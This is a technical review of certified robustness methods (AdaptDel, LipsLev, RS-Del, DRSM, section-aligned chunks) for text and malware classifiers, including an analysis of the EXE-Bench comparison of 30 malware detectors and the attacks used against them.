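If one edit could change the deletion rate of a 1,000-byte file from 99.5% to 50%, deletion would leave about 5 bytes of the original file and about 500 of the edited one. A base classifier that used only length would then classify the two differently, so no certificate could hold.

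Even a small change in the rate invalidates the fixed-rate argument. That argument pairs deletion patterns of the two files that leave the same remnant, and relies on every pair having the same ratio of probabilities. Suppose the original has n elements and rate p, and the attacked version has m elements and rate q. For a shared remnant of k elements, the ratio is now

[q^(m−k) × (1 − q)^k] / [p^(n−k) × (1 − p)^k].

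If q equals p, this reduces to p^(m−n) and k drops out. Otherwise the ratio depends on how much of the text survives.

If a rule keeps ten words on average from a 100-word text, its deletion rate is 90%. An attacker who inserts one word raises the rate to 90.1%. At a fixed rate of 90%, every matched remnant would become 0.90 times as likely. With the variable rate, the factor is 1.006 for an empty remnant, 0.90 for one of ten words and 0.81 for one of twenty. A base classifier that finds spam mainly in long remnants therefore loses more votes than one that finds it mainly in short ones, and the defender cannot tell from the vote share which kind of classifier it is.

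### The knapsack bound

Huang and colleagues assume the worst arrangement of votes, which they find by solving a bounded knapsack problem. The items to choose from are the deletion patterns that keep only elements shared by the original and attacked texts. Each pattern's weight is its probability under the original text, and its value is its probability under the attacked text.

As in the fixed-rate proof, the shared patterns must account for at least μ − 1 + p^u of the votes, where μ is the vote share on the original and u is the number of original elements outside the longest common subsequence. The worst base classifier places these votes on the patterns with the least total value. The problem is "bounded" because the number of patterns of each kind is limited. If the texts share N elements, only C(N, k) patterns keep k of them.

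The ratio of value to weight rises or falls steadily with k, so a greedy method works. It starts with the patterns that lose the most probability and stops when it has accounted for the required votes. The method starts with the longest remnants if the attack raises the deletion rate, and with the shortest if the attack lowers it. Because of rounding, the result is valid but not necessarily tight.

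In the example, suppose 95% of the original's remnants receive the label "spam". After one insertion, the fixed-rate bound guarantees that at least 85.5% of remnants still receive it, and the knapsack bound guarantees 85.3%. Adapting the rate to length weakens the guarantee only slightly when the rate changes slowly.

This bound compares two particular texts. With an arbitrary rule for the deletion rate, the defender would have to compute the bound for every text within the radius, although the votes would need estimating only once. If the rate depends only on length, the bound needs only the vote share, the lengths of the two texts and the length of their common subsequence. The defender can then check each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts instead of each text. For a radius of six, there are 84 combinations, including those with fewer than six edits. The published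 pseudocode mistakenly returns the first radius that fails the check instead of the last one that passes, but the explanation beside it gives the right rule.

### Results on text

AdaptDel's rule for a text of n words is

deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is the number of words that a text of average length keeps at that rate. For IMDB, with a minimum of 90%, k is 23. A review of average length or less loses 90% of its words, while a 1,000-word review loses 97.7% and still keeps about 23.

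The rule gives long texts a radius in proportion to their length. The 1,000-word review could have a radius of up to 29 words, compared with 6 at a fixed 90% deletion rate. The trade-off remains because substitutions don't change a text's length or its deletion rate, so the fixed-rate ceiling still applies to them.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group. The search maximizes the radius while holding certified accuracy above a set minimum, which was 75% on three datasets and 40% on Yelp. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one A100 GPU. A text whose length is near the edge of its group may get a smaller radius, because a few insertions or deletions could move it into a group with a different rate.

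Huang and colleagues tested both versions on four text datasets, again with RoBERTa, but not on executables. The table compares the two versions with CERT-ED at a fixed deletion rate of 90%, giving clean accuracy and then the mean certified radius in words.

| Dataset | No smoothing | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five-star reviews) | 69.25% | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
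| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

The paper's own table attaches the wrong dataset names to two of these rows, as its separate results for different minimum rates make clear.

Huang and colleagues report an average gain in mean radius of over 50%. Basic AdaptDel gains only 14% to 32% over CERT-ED. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN but gains just 3% on Yelp. Much of the larger gain seems to come from deleting more words, not from the search. With a minimum rate of 95%, basic AdaptDel reaches a mean radius of 11.58 on SpamAssassin and 9.64 on LUN, and is more accurate than AdaptDel+ on both. A fixed rate of 95%, which limits the radius to 13 words, might also have closed part of the gap, but the comparison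 does not include one.

They also report that the number of altered texts covered by a typical certificate grows by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each further edit multiplies the number of texts by more than a million, so the increase amounts to only about five more edited words.

The larger certificates brought no visible benefit in tests of five known attacks on 200 texts per dataset. On IMDB, for example, 48.5% of texts survived an attack that substitutes similar words, compared with 53.0% for CERT-ED, though with so few texts the difference may be due to chance.

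### What AdaptDel would need for executables

Length-dependent deletion rates should suit program files, which vary in length far more than film reviews do. This is an inference, because no one has published a test on program files. For example, a rule could have a minimum deletion rate of 99.5% and keep 1,250 bytes of any file longer than 250,000 bytes, which is about what a typical Sleipnir2 file keeps at that rate.

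| File length | Bytes kept at a fixed 99.5% | Largest radius | Bytes kept with the length rule | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 bytes | 500 | 138 bytes | 500 | 138 bytes |
| 250,000 bytes | 1,250 | 138 bytes | 1,250 | 138 bytes |
| 1,000,000 bytes | 5,000 | 138 bytes | 1,250 | 554 bytes |
| 2,097,152 bytes | 10,486 | 138 bytes | 1,250 | 1,162 bytes |

The gain for long files is modest, because a radius of 1,162 bytes is still far below the 17.2 KB that a typical displacement attack changes. MalConv would also need retraining on remnants made by the new rule. It would lose file length as a clue for files over 250,000 bytes, because their remnants would all be about the same length.

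The length rule could make padding attacks more effective, because added bytes raise the deletion rate for the whole file. If an attacker appends a million bytes to a 250,000-byte program, a fixed rate of 99.5% still leaves about 1,250 bytes of the original program in each remnant, while the length rule would leave about 250.

Calculating the radius would need work too. For text, it takes less than 5% of the running time, and AdaptDel+ certifies a SpamAssassin email in 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.3 for CERT-ED. But Huang and colleagues estimate that the number of steps can grow with the fourth power of the radius. Checking every radius up to 1,162 would involve about 263 million combinations of edits, compared with 84 for a radius of six. A binary search would reduce this to a few million, if failure at one radius always means failure at larger ones. A proof that one kind of edit is always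 the worst, like the one for fixed rates, would make the search unnecessary.

### A certificate from one pass

AdaptDel still makes 5,000 calls to the base classifier. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that needs only one. LipsLev uses no smoothing or sampling, so its guarantee is deterministic and applies to the network itself.

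The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let g be the winning class's lead over another class, and suppose one edit can change that lead by at most G. The verdict cannot switch to that class until the edits use up the lead, so the certified radius is

r = floor(g / G),

taking the smallest value over all the other classes. If the lead is 2.6 and G is 1, any two edits are safe.

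G is hard to find because the network turns a text into a sequence of vectors, which ordinary edit distance cannot compare. LipsLev uses the ERP distance, a 2004 extension of edit distance. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then work layer by layer to bound the effect of one edit.

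1. The embedding layer turns each character into a vector. One edit changes this sequence by at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
2. A convolution filter that spans q characters includes each character in up to q windows. The bound grows by a factor equal to the sum of the sizes of the filter weights at those q positions.
3. The next step replaces negative responses with zero, which cannot increase the distance.
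4. The network adds up the responses over all positions. The difference between two such sums is never larger than the ERP distance between the sequences.
5. The final layer multiplies the bound by the size of the difference between the two classes' weights.

Multiplying these factors gives G. For an ordinarily trained network, G is far too large to be useful. On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, it was 129 or more, and no text had a certificate for even one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This greatly reduces accuracy. With the Euclidean norm, for example, accuracy on SST-2 validation texts fell from 87.2% to 66.6%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 55.7%.

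### How much LipsLev certifies, and how fast

The main experiments used character-level networks with one convolution layer. On AG-News, the best network classified 74.80% of the first 1,000 test texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% at an edit distance of one and 13.93% at a distance of two.

Some of the shortfall is due to the bound rather than the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every possible single edit and found that 62.07% of the texts withstand all of them. LipsLev therefore certifies fewer than two thirds of the texts that are safe at a distance of one. At a distance of two, an attack left 46.47% of the texts correctly classified, so the true share of safe texts is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

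LipsLev took 0.0097 seconds per text with this network, about 3,000 times as fast as trying every single edit, which took 29 seconds. Across all four datasets, it was between about 900 and 165,000 times as fast as exhaustive checking and interval bound propagation, an older method that tracks the range of values each layer can produce. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the gain as four to seven orders of magnitude, which is more than their timings support.

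They also ran RS-Del at 90% deletion on the same AG-News network. It took 1.68 seconds per text, reached 48.20% clean accuracy, and certified only 4.60% of texts at a distance of one. However, the network had been trained on whole texts, while RS-Del normally trains its base classifier on shortened ones. CERT-ED, which trains on shortened texts, reached 93.33% clean accuracy on AG-News with a typical radius of two words. That radius covers any single-character edit, because even inserting or removing a space counts as at most two word edits. Deletion was evidently the stronger method there, although CERT-ED's RoBERTa is also a much more capable network than one convolution layer.

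### What LipsLev would need for MalConv

MalConv is closer to these networks than most modern text classifiers are, because it reads bytes directly and has a single convolution stage. LipsLev does not cover transformers, and it loses accuracy as layers are added. But no one has applied LipsLev to program files. Ponte and colleagues listed only randomized and de-randomized smoothing as certified defenses that researchers had adapted to Windows malware. The changes that MalConv would need are again inferred from the proof and from MalConv's design.

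The first obstacle is the spacing of MalConv's windows. LipsLev's filters move one character at a time, so an insertion changes only the windows around it and shifts the rest intact. MalConv's filters move 500 bytes at a time, so one inserted byte can change every later window, and the bound on a single edit would grow with the file. Moving the filters one byte at a time would solve this but multiply the number of windows by 500. Gibert and colleagues measured 0.013 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, which would become about 6.5 seconds and remove much of the advantage of a single pass.

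Max pooling would also limit the radius. The proof still holds if the strongest response replaces the sum, as long as responses cannot be negative, but the lead of the winning class can no longer keep growing with the length of the file. If MalConv's 128 filters had the same normalization as the best AG-News network, the lead could never exceed the square root of 128, so no file could have a radius above 11 bytes.

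Summing or averaging would remove this ceiling. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove a bound for averages in which the effect of one edit shrinks as the text gets longer, and they found longer texts easier to certify. The AG-News texts that LipsLev certified had an average of 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others. But when Raff and colleagues tried averaging for malware, it worked worse than max pooling.

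MalConv's filters are 50 to 100 times as wide as LipsLev's, so the sum in the second step would have 500 terms instead of 5 or 10. Dividing by this constant would weaken the signals unless training concentrated the weights on a few positions. MalConv's gating would also need its own bound. Even on text, the radii are small. On Fake-News, a collection of much longer articles, LipsLev certified 88.93% of texts at a distance of one but only 4.27% at ten. Reaching RS-Del's 137 bytes on programs would require a far larger lead relative to the effect of each edit.

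*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies a certification technique to MalConv by adding random Gaussian noise to the eight numbers that represent each byte. With 40% of the bytes corrupted, the smoothed network was 94.76% accurate, compared with 65.54% for the ordinary one. However, the smoothed network's resistance to random corruption is weak evidence that it would resist a deliberate attack. At the noise level used, 0.3, the standard certificate for Gaussian noise covers a Euclidean distance of at most about 0.95 after 4,000 unanimous votes. That may not cover even one replaced byte, depending on how far apart the learned byte vectors are, and it does not cover insertions.

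## EXE-Bench and the comparison of thirty detectors on the same data

The accuracy and attack figures for RS-Del, DRSM and section-aligned chunks are hard to compare because they were measured on different files, at different false alarm rates and under different attack settings. In July 2026, Ponte and colleagues published EXE-Bench, a comparison of 30 static detectors that they trained on the same files and tested in the same way. They measured accuracy on files like those used in training and on later files, resistance to three attacks, and speed. A detector built on hand-designed features came first, just ahead of a plain neural network called BBDnn. Smoothing lowered both the overall scores and the robustness scores of BBDnn and MalConv.

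### The detectors and their training files

The best-performing detector, EMBER GBDT, classifies files with a large collection of small decision trees instead of feeding raw bytes to a network. The trees use a fixed set of features extracted from each file, such as header fields, imported functions, and statistics about bytes and text strings.

Five other detectors are ordinary neural networks. MalConv reads the first 2 MB of a file, and AvastConv and NGramConv read the first 500 KB. BBDnn, which Coull and Gardner analyzed in 2019, reads the first 100 KB. ResNet18, originally an image classifier, treats each file as a grayscale picture.

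The remaining 24 detectors are smoothed versions of MalConv, AvastConv, NGramConv and BBDnn. Each network has one version with random deletion, one with byte masking and four with chunk voting. One chunk version uses chunks of a fixed size (32,768 bytes in the paper's example), and another uses a fixed number of chunks, as in DRSM (12 in the example). The other two use chunks that each cover a fixed percentage of the file, taken at random positions in one version and in order in the other.

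For training, Ponte and colleagues retrieved 749,986 of the 800,000 labeled programs in EMBER, all from 2017 or earlier. They randomly assigned 80% of them, about 600,000 files, to training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

### Four scores and their average

The performance score, P, is the F1 score on the EMBER test files. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms in one number:

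F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious files detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malicious files missed.

The temporal score, T, is the average F1 on files from later periods, weighted by the number of files in each period. If a detector scores 0 on a period with two files and 0.8 on a period with 100, the weighted average is 0.78, whereas a simple average would be 0.4.

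The robustness score, R, is roughly the share of altered malware that a detector still detects, averaged over all edit distances between the original and altered files. R is the area under the curve of this share against edit distance, divided by the largest edit distance in the experiments so that a perfect detector scores 1.

The inference score, I, is e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file on an ordinary processor. A detector that takes 0.1 seconds scores 0.90, and one that takes 3 seconds scores 0.05.

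The overall score, S, is the plain average of the four. For MalConv with deletion, it is (0.96 + 0.53 + 0.14 + 0.19) / 4, or 0.46.

| Detector | Test files (P) | Later files (T) | Robustness (R) | Speed (I) | Overall (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, plain | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
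| BBDnn, fixed number of chunks | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| BBDnn, percentage chunks in order | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| BBDnn, percentage chunks at random | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| BBDnn, deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| BBDnn, masking | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| MalConv, plain | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| MalConv, fixed number of chunks | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
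| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| MalConv, percentage chunks in order | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| MalConv, percentage chunks at random | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| MalConv, deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| MalConv, masking | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On the test files, deletion lowers MalConv's F1 by 0.03 and fixed-size chunks lower it by 0.05, while deletion slightly improves BBDnn's. AvastConv has an F1 of 0.78 on its own and 0.97 with deletion. Its low score without smoothing in EXE-Bench probably reflects a training or threshold problem that happened not to affect the smoothed version, since Gibert and colleagues had measured 98.7% accuracy for the plain AvastConv on BODMAS files.

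Masking fails badly on BBDnn, which scores an F1 of only 0.67 with it on the EMBER test set. A program that called every file malicious would score 0.70, because the test set has about 35,000 benign and 40,000 malicious files.

### Accuracy on later files

Ponte and colleagues used Speakeasy, a collection of files gathered in January and April 2022, to measure how the detectors age. They sorted the files by the date in the PE header into ten four-month periods, starting in January 2019. About 43,500 of the 125,921 files fall within those periods.

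Almost every detector does much worse on these files. EMBER GBDT falls from 0.99 to 0.78 and MalConv from 0.99 to 0.52. Smoothing makes little difference to MalConv, which scores between 0.45 and 0.56 in all its versions. BBDnn with fixed-size chunks scores almost the same as plain BBDnn, and its other smoothed versions score about 0.1 lower.

Ponte and colleagues suggest that several chunk-voting detectors place near the top of the temporal ranking because voting over fixed-size chunks gives more weight to headers, which change less over the years than code and data do. The scores do not support this explanation. Fixed-size chunks lowered the temporal score of BBDnn, MalConv and NGramConv, and raised it only for AvastConv, whose plain version scored 0.03. Voting should also reduce the influence of the headers in a long file, where they usually affect only one vote.

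Age may not be the main cause of the drop either. If files gradually became less similar to the training data, scores should fall steadily, but those of the best six detectors fluctuate from period to period. Speakeasy also comes from a different source than EMBER, which Ponte and colleagues acknowledge could bias the result.

The dates are uncertain because a malware author can write any date into the header. The team looked for better dates on VirusTotal but found only a third of the files there, and 45% of those had a first submission date later than Speakeasy's collection date. The most recent period contains 43% of all the files, so the temporal score depends heavily on how well a detector does in early 2022.

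### Injected benign content

The robustness test used 5,000 programs from the EMBER test set. Ponte and colleagues chose programs that were not packed (compressed or encrypted) to avoid breaking them, so the results may not carry over to packed malware, which is common.

The comparison included three black-box attacks. FullDOS overwrites the DOS header. Content-shift inserts up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section. GAMMA adds 5 to 50 sections of content from benign programs, which can total several megabytes.

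Ponte and colleagues tested the smoothed detectors only on files they had prepared against other detectors, because attacking the smoothed detectors directly would have taken too much computation. They tested the plain networks on those files and also on attacks aimed at the networks themselves. They point out that this difference may favor the smoothed detectors, which makes those detectors' low scores more striking. For GAMMA, however, the advantage may be small, since Huang and colleagues found that transferred GAMMA attacks almost always fooled RS-Del.

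The robustness score mostly measures resistance to GAMMA, because the horizontal axis of the curve counts bytes. If the largest change in the experiments was 4 MB, changes of up to 4,096 bytes make up about 0.1% of the area under the curve. The 137 bytes that RS-Del can certify make up 0.003%. A detector could fail completely against header attacks, or resist them perfectly, with no visible effect on its score.

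According to Ponte and colleagues, smoothing fails because GAMMA dilutes the file with benign content. A smoothed detector bases each vote on a small part of the file, and after the attack, the votes on largely benign parts outnumber the votes on the original malware.

A malicious program of 250,000 bytes fills eight chunks of 32,768 bytes. The 2.1 MB that GAMMA typically added in Huang and colleagues' experiments would fill another 64. If a chunk-voting detector correctly classifies the added chunks as benign, their votes outnumber the other eight and it misclassifies the whole file. Plain MalConv can still detect such a file from a few revealing windows.

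The explanation fits BBDnn less well. Ponte and colleagues truncated every file to the network's input length before deletion or masking, because the full-length copies did not fit in their GPU's 24 GB of memory. BBDnn with deletion therefore receives the same first 100 KB as plain BBDnn, and content beyond that point affects neither. Deletion still lowered the robustness score from 0.79 to 0.61. Added content could explain this drop only if it falls within the first 100 KB, for example when a 50 KB program leaves half of the window free.

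That short window may also inflate BBDnn's robustness score. GAMMA's added sections often lie beyond the first 100 KB, so adding more of them gains the attacker nothing. Ponte and colleagues suggest this and list it among the benchmark's limitations. BBDnn's score of 0.79 is therefore little evidence of how it would respond to changes within the part it reads. Content-shift does change that part of a longer program, but it barely counts toward the score. BBDnn also never reads malicious code after the first 100 KB, a weakness that the robustness score does not measure.

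Window length does not fully explain the robustness scores, because AvastConv and NGramConv read a quarter as much as MalConv and score even lower, at 0.01 and 0.06. EMBER GBDT, which has no such window, scores 0.80. Its robustness seems to come from its features, many of which describe headers and imported functions that added sections leave largely intact.

### Why chunk voting did better in earlier tests

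These results appear to contradict the tests published with the chunk-voting methods. In DRSM's own tests, GAMMA almost never succeeded against the 12-chunk version, but in EXE-Bench, MalConv with a fixed number of chunks scores only 0.11 for robustness.

Gibert and colleagues also found that smoothing helped against GAMMA, including in a detector that deleted 3% of the bytes. The table compares the four tests, all of which used MalConv as the base classifier.

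| Test | Content that GAMMA added | How the attacker reached the smoothed detector | MalConv alone, still detected | With deletion | With chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM's developers | Amount not reported | Directly, from verdicts only | 76% | Not tested | 99% |
| Gibert and colleagues | Ten sections, limited relative to file size | Directly, from scores | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, Sleipnir2 | Typically 2.1 MB | Directly, from scores | 0.8% | 45.9% | Not tested |
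| Huang and colleagues, Sleipnir2 | Typically 2.1 MB | By transfer from MalConv | 0.8% | 0.4% | Not tested |
| Ponte and colleagues | Up to 50 sections, no limit relative to file size | By transfer only | About 18% | About 14% | About 11% |

The last row gives the robustness scores as percentages. These scores are averages over all amounts of change and all three attacks, and they include malware that the detector missed before any attack, so they are not directly comparable with the figures in the other rows.

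The results most likely disagree because the experiments allowed different amounts of added content. Smoothing did well when Gibert and colleagues limited that amount, and poorly in the two experiments that allowed several megabytes. Gibert and colleagues had warned that large amounts of benign content would defeat their detector. The attacker's access can't explain the difference, since the smoothed detectors faced direct attacks in 2024 and only transferred attacks in EXE-Bench.

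The DRSM result is probably also partly due to the weakness of that attack, which used only the detector's verdicts and did poorly even against MalConv. DRSM's false alarm rate is also unknown, and a detector that tends to label files malicious will appear to resist any attack.

Gibert and colleagues also got their result with smaller chunks, of 512 bytes rather than the 32,768 in the EXE-Bench example. Larger chunks leave short programs with few votes, though against megabytes of benign content the proportions matter more than the number of votes. Ponte and colleagues also do not mention padding the sections to align them with the chunks, so they may have tested the detector without the step that covers insertions.

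No experiment has varied the amount of content, the chunk size and the training data one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Across the tests, however, chunk voting withstands moderate amounts of injected content but fails when a file has more benign content than malicious content.

Three of EXE-Bench's authors, Daniel Gibert, Luca Demetrio and Battista Biggio, also built the section-aligned defense. Demetrio, Biggio and Fabio Roli, another of the benchmark's authors, helped develop GAMMA. The poor result for chunk voting is more credible because authors usually have a reason to present their own defense well.

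### Speed and its effect on the ranking

Ponte and colleagues timed the detectors on 1,000 Speakeasy files of roughly average length. The published scores imply these times per file:

| Version | MalConv | BBDnn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Fixed-size chunks | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Percentage chunks at random | 0.17 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| Deletion, 100 copies | 1.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
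| Masking, 100 copies | 2.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Chunk voting is surprisingly faster than the plain network, even though the chunks together contain as many bytes as the whole input. Ponte and colleagues attribute this to the small size of each chunk. The plain network may also spend time on padding that the chunk version skips. The gain is only about 0.01 seconds for MalConv and BBDnn, and some of that may be rounding, but NGramConv's time halved from about 0.08 to 0.04 seconds.

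Gibert and colleagues found chunk voting slower than the plain network, but their 512-byte chunks required hundreds of calls per file, whereas a detector with 12 chunks needs only 12. The processor in EXE-Bench also had 24 cores, which helps when work can be split into independent pieces, and few of the laptops Ponte and colleagues have in mind are as powerful.

Deletion and masking take close to 100 times as long as the plain network because the network has to classify 100 copies of each file. Deletion was the slowest version of BBDnn, but masking was slower than deletion for MalConv.

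Speed has a large effect on the ranking. BBDnn with deletion ranks 22nd of the 30 detectors by overall score but fourth without the speed score, behind EMBER GBDT, plain BBDnn and BBDnn with fixed-size chunks. MalConv with deletion would average 0.54 over the other three scores, ahead of every chunk-voting MalConv and just behind plain MalConv at 0.56. The ranking without speed is more useful for a service that analyzes files overnight.

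Ponte and colleagues chose to weight the four scores equally, but they provide an online dashboard where users can set their own weights. The formula for the speed score also affects the results. Going from 0.02 to 1.7 seconds lowers MalConv's overall score by 0.20, but any further delay can lower it by at most another 0.05. Ponte and colleagues correctly write that the smoothed detectors would have ranked even lower with their full computation, but the formula limits how far their scores could fall. A certificate with 5,000 copies would take MalConv about 83 seconds at the measured speed, and its overall score would still be 0.41.

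Most smoothed detectors were practical to train. MalConv took 19.5 hours to train without smoothing, 2.9 with deletion and 2.1 with fixed-size chunks, but 146 with masking. EMBER GBDT took about seven hours, nearly all of it spent extracting features. Once the features are available, retraining takes four minutes, which helps a vendor that updates its detector often.

### Tuning the false alarm rate

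Ponte and colleagues set the threshold of each plain detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of benign files. They kept a simple majority vote for the smoothed detectors because they believed changing the output might interfere with the certificate.

RS-Del shows that this is unnecessary. Huang and colleagues tuned both MalConv's threshold and the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict. The certificates still hold because the proof covers any base classifier and accounts for the required share of votes.

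Chunk voting allows the same adjustments, provided that the defender chooses the thresholds in advance. Suppose the detector labels a file malicious when at least t of its chunks vote that way, and a patch can change at most Δ chunks. With n_m malicious votes, a malicious verdict is safe if n_m ≥ t + Δ, and a benign verdict is safe if n_m + Δ < t. In a detector with 12 chunks and Δ = 2, lowering t from 6 to 3 reduces the votes needed to certify malware from eight to five. It also reduces the number of malicious votes a certified benign file can have from three to zero.

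The scores of the smoothed detectors are hard to interpret without a fixed false alarm rate. On the EMBER test set, an F1 of 0.94 could mean that a detector misses 11% of the malware and raises no false alarms, or that it catches all the malware but wrongly flags 15% of benign files, which no vendor would accept.

F1 penalizes false alarms, as Ponte and colleagues point out, but the robustness score does not, because it counts only malware. A program that called every file malicious would have a robustness score of 1 and a speed score close to 1. Even with a temporal score of zero, its overall score would be 0.67, the same as plain MalConv's. This is a practical concern, because BBDnn with masking has the third-highest robustness score of all 30 detectors, 0.62, although its F1 is worse than that of a program that flags everything.

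### The missing certificates

EXE-Bench does not measure certified accuracy, which is what the smoothed detectors are mainly designed to provide. Ponte and colleagues explain that estimating it for RS-Del would require about 4,000 copies of each file. This is a good reason to omit it for deletion and masking, but not for chunk voting with a fixed chunk size or a fixed number of chunks. In chunk voting, the certificate follows from votes the detector has already counted, so measuring certified accuracy would have taken almost no extra computation.

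A rough figure for deletion would also have been practical, because a second set of 100 copies can be enough for a useful certificate and would only double the time per file.

EXE-Bench does not give the deletion probability of its deletion detectors, so it is unclear whether they could certify anything. BBDnn's F1 of 0.98 would be remarkable if deletion had removed 99.5% of its input, leaving about 500 bytes of each file. On VTFeed, MalConv's accuracy fell to 86.9% at a deletion probability of only 99%, so BBDnn's score suggests a much lower rate. The short training times suggest a higher one, since heavy deletion leaves less to process, though the networks may simply have needed fewer passes. Gibert and colleagues used 3% in 2024, a rate too low to certify robustness to even a single edit. If EXE-Bench used the same rate, its deletion detectors had no certified robustness to measure.

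## Scattered edits and contiguous blocks compared on one file

RS-Del certifies 137 edits, DRSM several hundred kilobytes, and the section-aligned detector a percentage of the file, but each figure refers to a different kind of change. To compare them on one file, suppose a malicious program is exactly 2,097,152 bytes long, the 2 MB limit of both RS-Del and DRSM, and every vote in every scheme is for malware.

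RS-Del deletes 99.5% of the bytes and uses 4,000 votes to bound the winning label's share of the vote. DRSM-24 uses 24 votes, one for each chunk of about 87,400 bytes. The section-aligned detector uses 512-byte chunks, so it needs 4,096 votes. The headers fill the first two chunks. Gibert and colleagues tested this detector only on programs of up to 1 MB, but their proof sets no limit on length. The table gives the largest change that each certificate covers.

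| What the attacker does | RS-Del | DRSM-24 | Section-aligned chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites single bytes anywhere | 137 bytes | 12 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| Overwrites one contiguous block | 137 bytes | About 961,000 bytes | 1,048,064 bytes |
| Inserts a block between two sections near the start | 137 bytes | None | 2,095,104 bytes |
| Inserts bytes inside a section near the start | 137 bytes | None | None under the published theorem |
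| Only deletes bytes, near the start | 1,297 bytes | None | None under the published theorem |
| Appends bytes at the end | No limit | No limit | 2,097,152 bytes |

RS-Del's guarantee covers 137 edits of any kind, anywhere in the file, but it holds with 95% confidence, while the other two guarantees are deterministic. Both chunk detectors can lose half their votes and still flag the file, because a tie counts as malware. In DRSM-24, an attacker who overwrites one byte in each of 13 chunks could in the worst case turn a 24–0 vote for malware into 11–13, although the same certificate covers a single block of 961,000 bytes.

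The published rule for several patches would give even smaller numbers for scattered bytes, 6 for DRSM-24 and 1,024 for the section-aligned detector. It counts two chunks for every patch, but a single byte can touch only one.

An inserted byte changes its own DRSM chunk and every later one. With 12 votes to spare, DRSM-24 therefore covers insertions of any length in the second half of this file but none in the first half. The headers are at the start, so it does not cover attacks that enlarge them.

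The section-aligned detector handles insertions somewhat better than its theorem states. Inserting one byte into a section of 1,000 chunks changes at most those chunks and the two header chunks, and adds one new chunk. Together, these changes can reduce the lead by at most 2,005. The lead is 4,096, so the verdict stands. As long as the detector still locates the sections correctly, a one-byte insertion can change the verdict only in a section that fills about half the file or more.

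RS-Del and DRSM never read past 2 MB, so anything appended to this file has no effect on them.

In the first row, the section-aligned detector covers 15 times as many scattered overwrites as RS-Del does, so the rule that deletion protects against scattered edits and chunks protect against blocks fits DRSM but not every chunk-based detector. The section-aligned detector's budget is half the number of chunks, so it grows with the file, while RS-Del's stays at 137. With unanimous votes, the two budgets are equal for a file of about 141,000 bytes. A 50,000-byte program has only 98 chunks, enough for 49 scattered overwrites. RS-Del's advantage is that it covers small insertions and deletions anywhere in the file, whatever its layout.

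### When the votes are divided

Some of these schemes produce unanimous votes much more often than others. RS-Del's vote is nearly unanimous on the typical Sleipnir2 file. In Saha and colleagues' results, DRSM-24 reaches its maximum certificate, which requires a unanimous vote, on only 2.03% of the test files. All of those files are malware, so if half the test set is malicious, about one malicious file in 25 reaches the maximum. In the section-aligned detector with MalConv, about 40% of files have more than 95% of their chunks in agreement.

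The example therefore flatters DRSM-24 most. The next table repeats part of the comparison with about 80% of the votes for malware.

| | RS-Del | DRSM-24 | Section-aligned chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for malware | 3,200 of 4,000 | 19 of 24 | 3,277 of 4,096 |
| Scattered bytes overwritten | 68 bytes | 7 bytes | 1,229 bytes |
| One block overwritten | 68 bytes | About 524,000 bytes | 628,736 bytes |
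| One block inserted between sections near the start | 68 bytes | None | 1,256,448 bytes |

RS-Del loses half its radius, and the section-aligned detector loses about 40% of each budget.

### Which attacks each certificate covers

The next table compares the certificates for the 2 MB file, again with unanimous votes, to the median sizes of the five attacks that Huang and colleagues measured.

| Attack | Median size | RS-Del | DRSM-24 | Section-aligned chunks |
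|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 17 bytes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Disp | 17.2 KB | About 125 times too large | Covered if the headers and code are in the first half of the file | Covered if the code fills less than about half the file |
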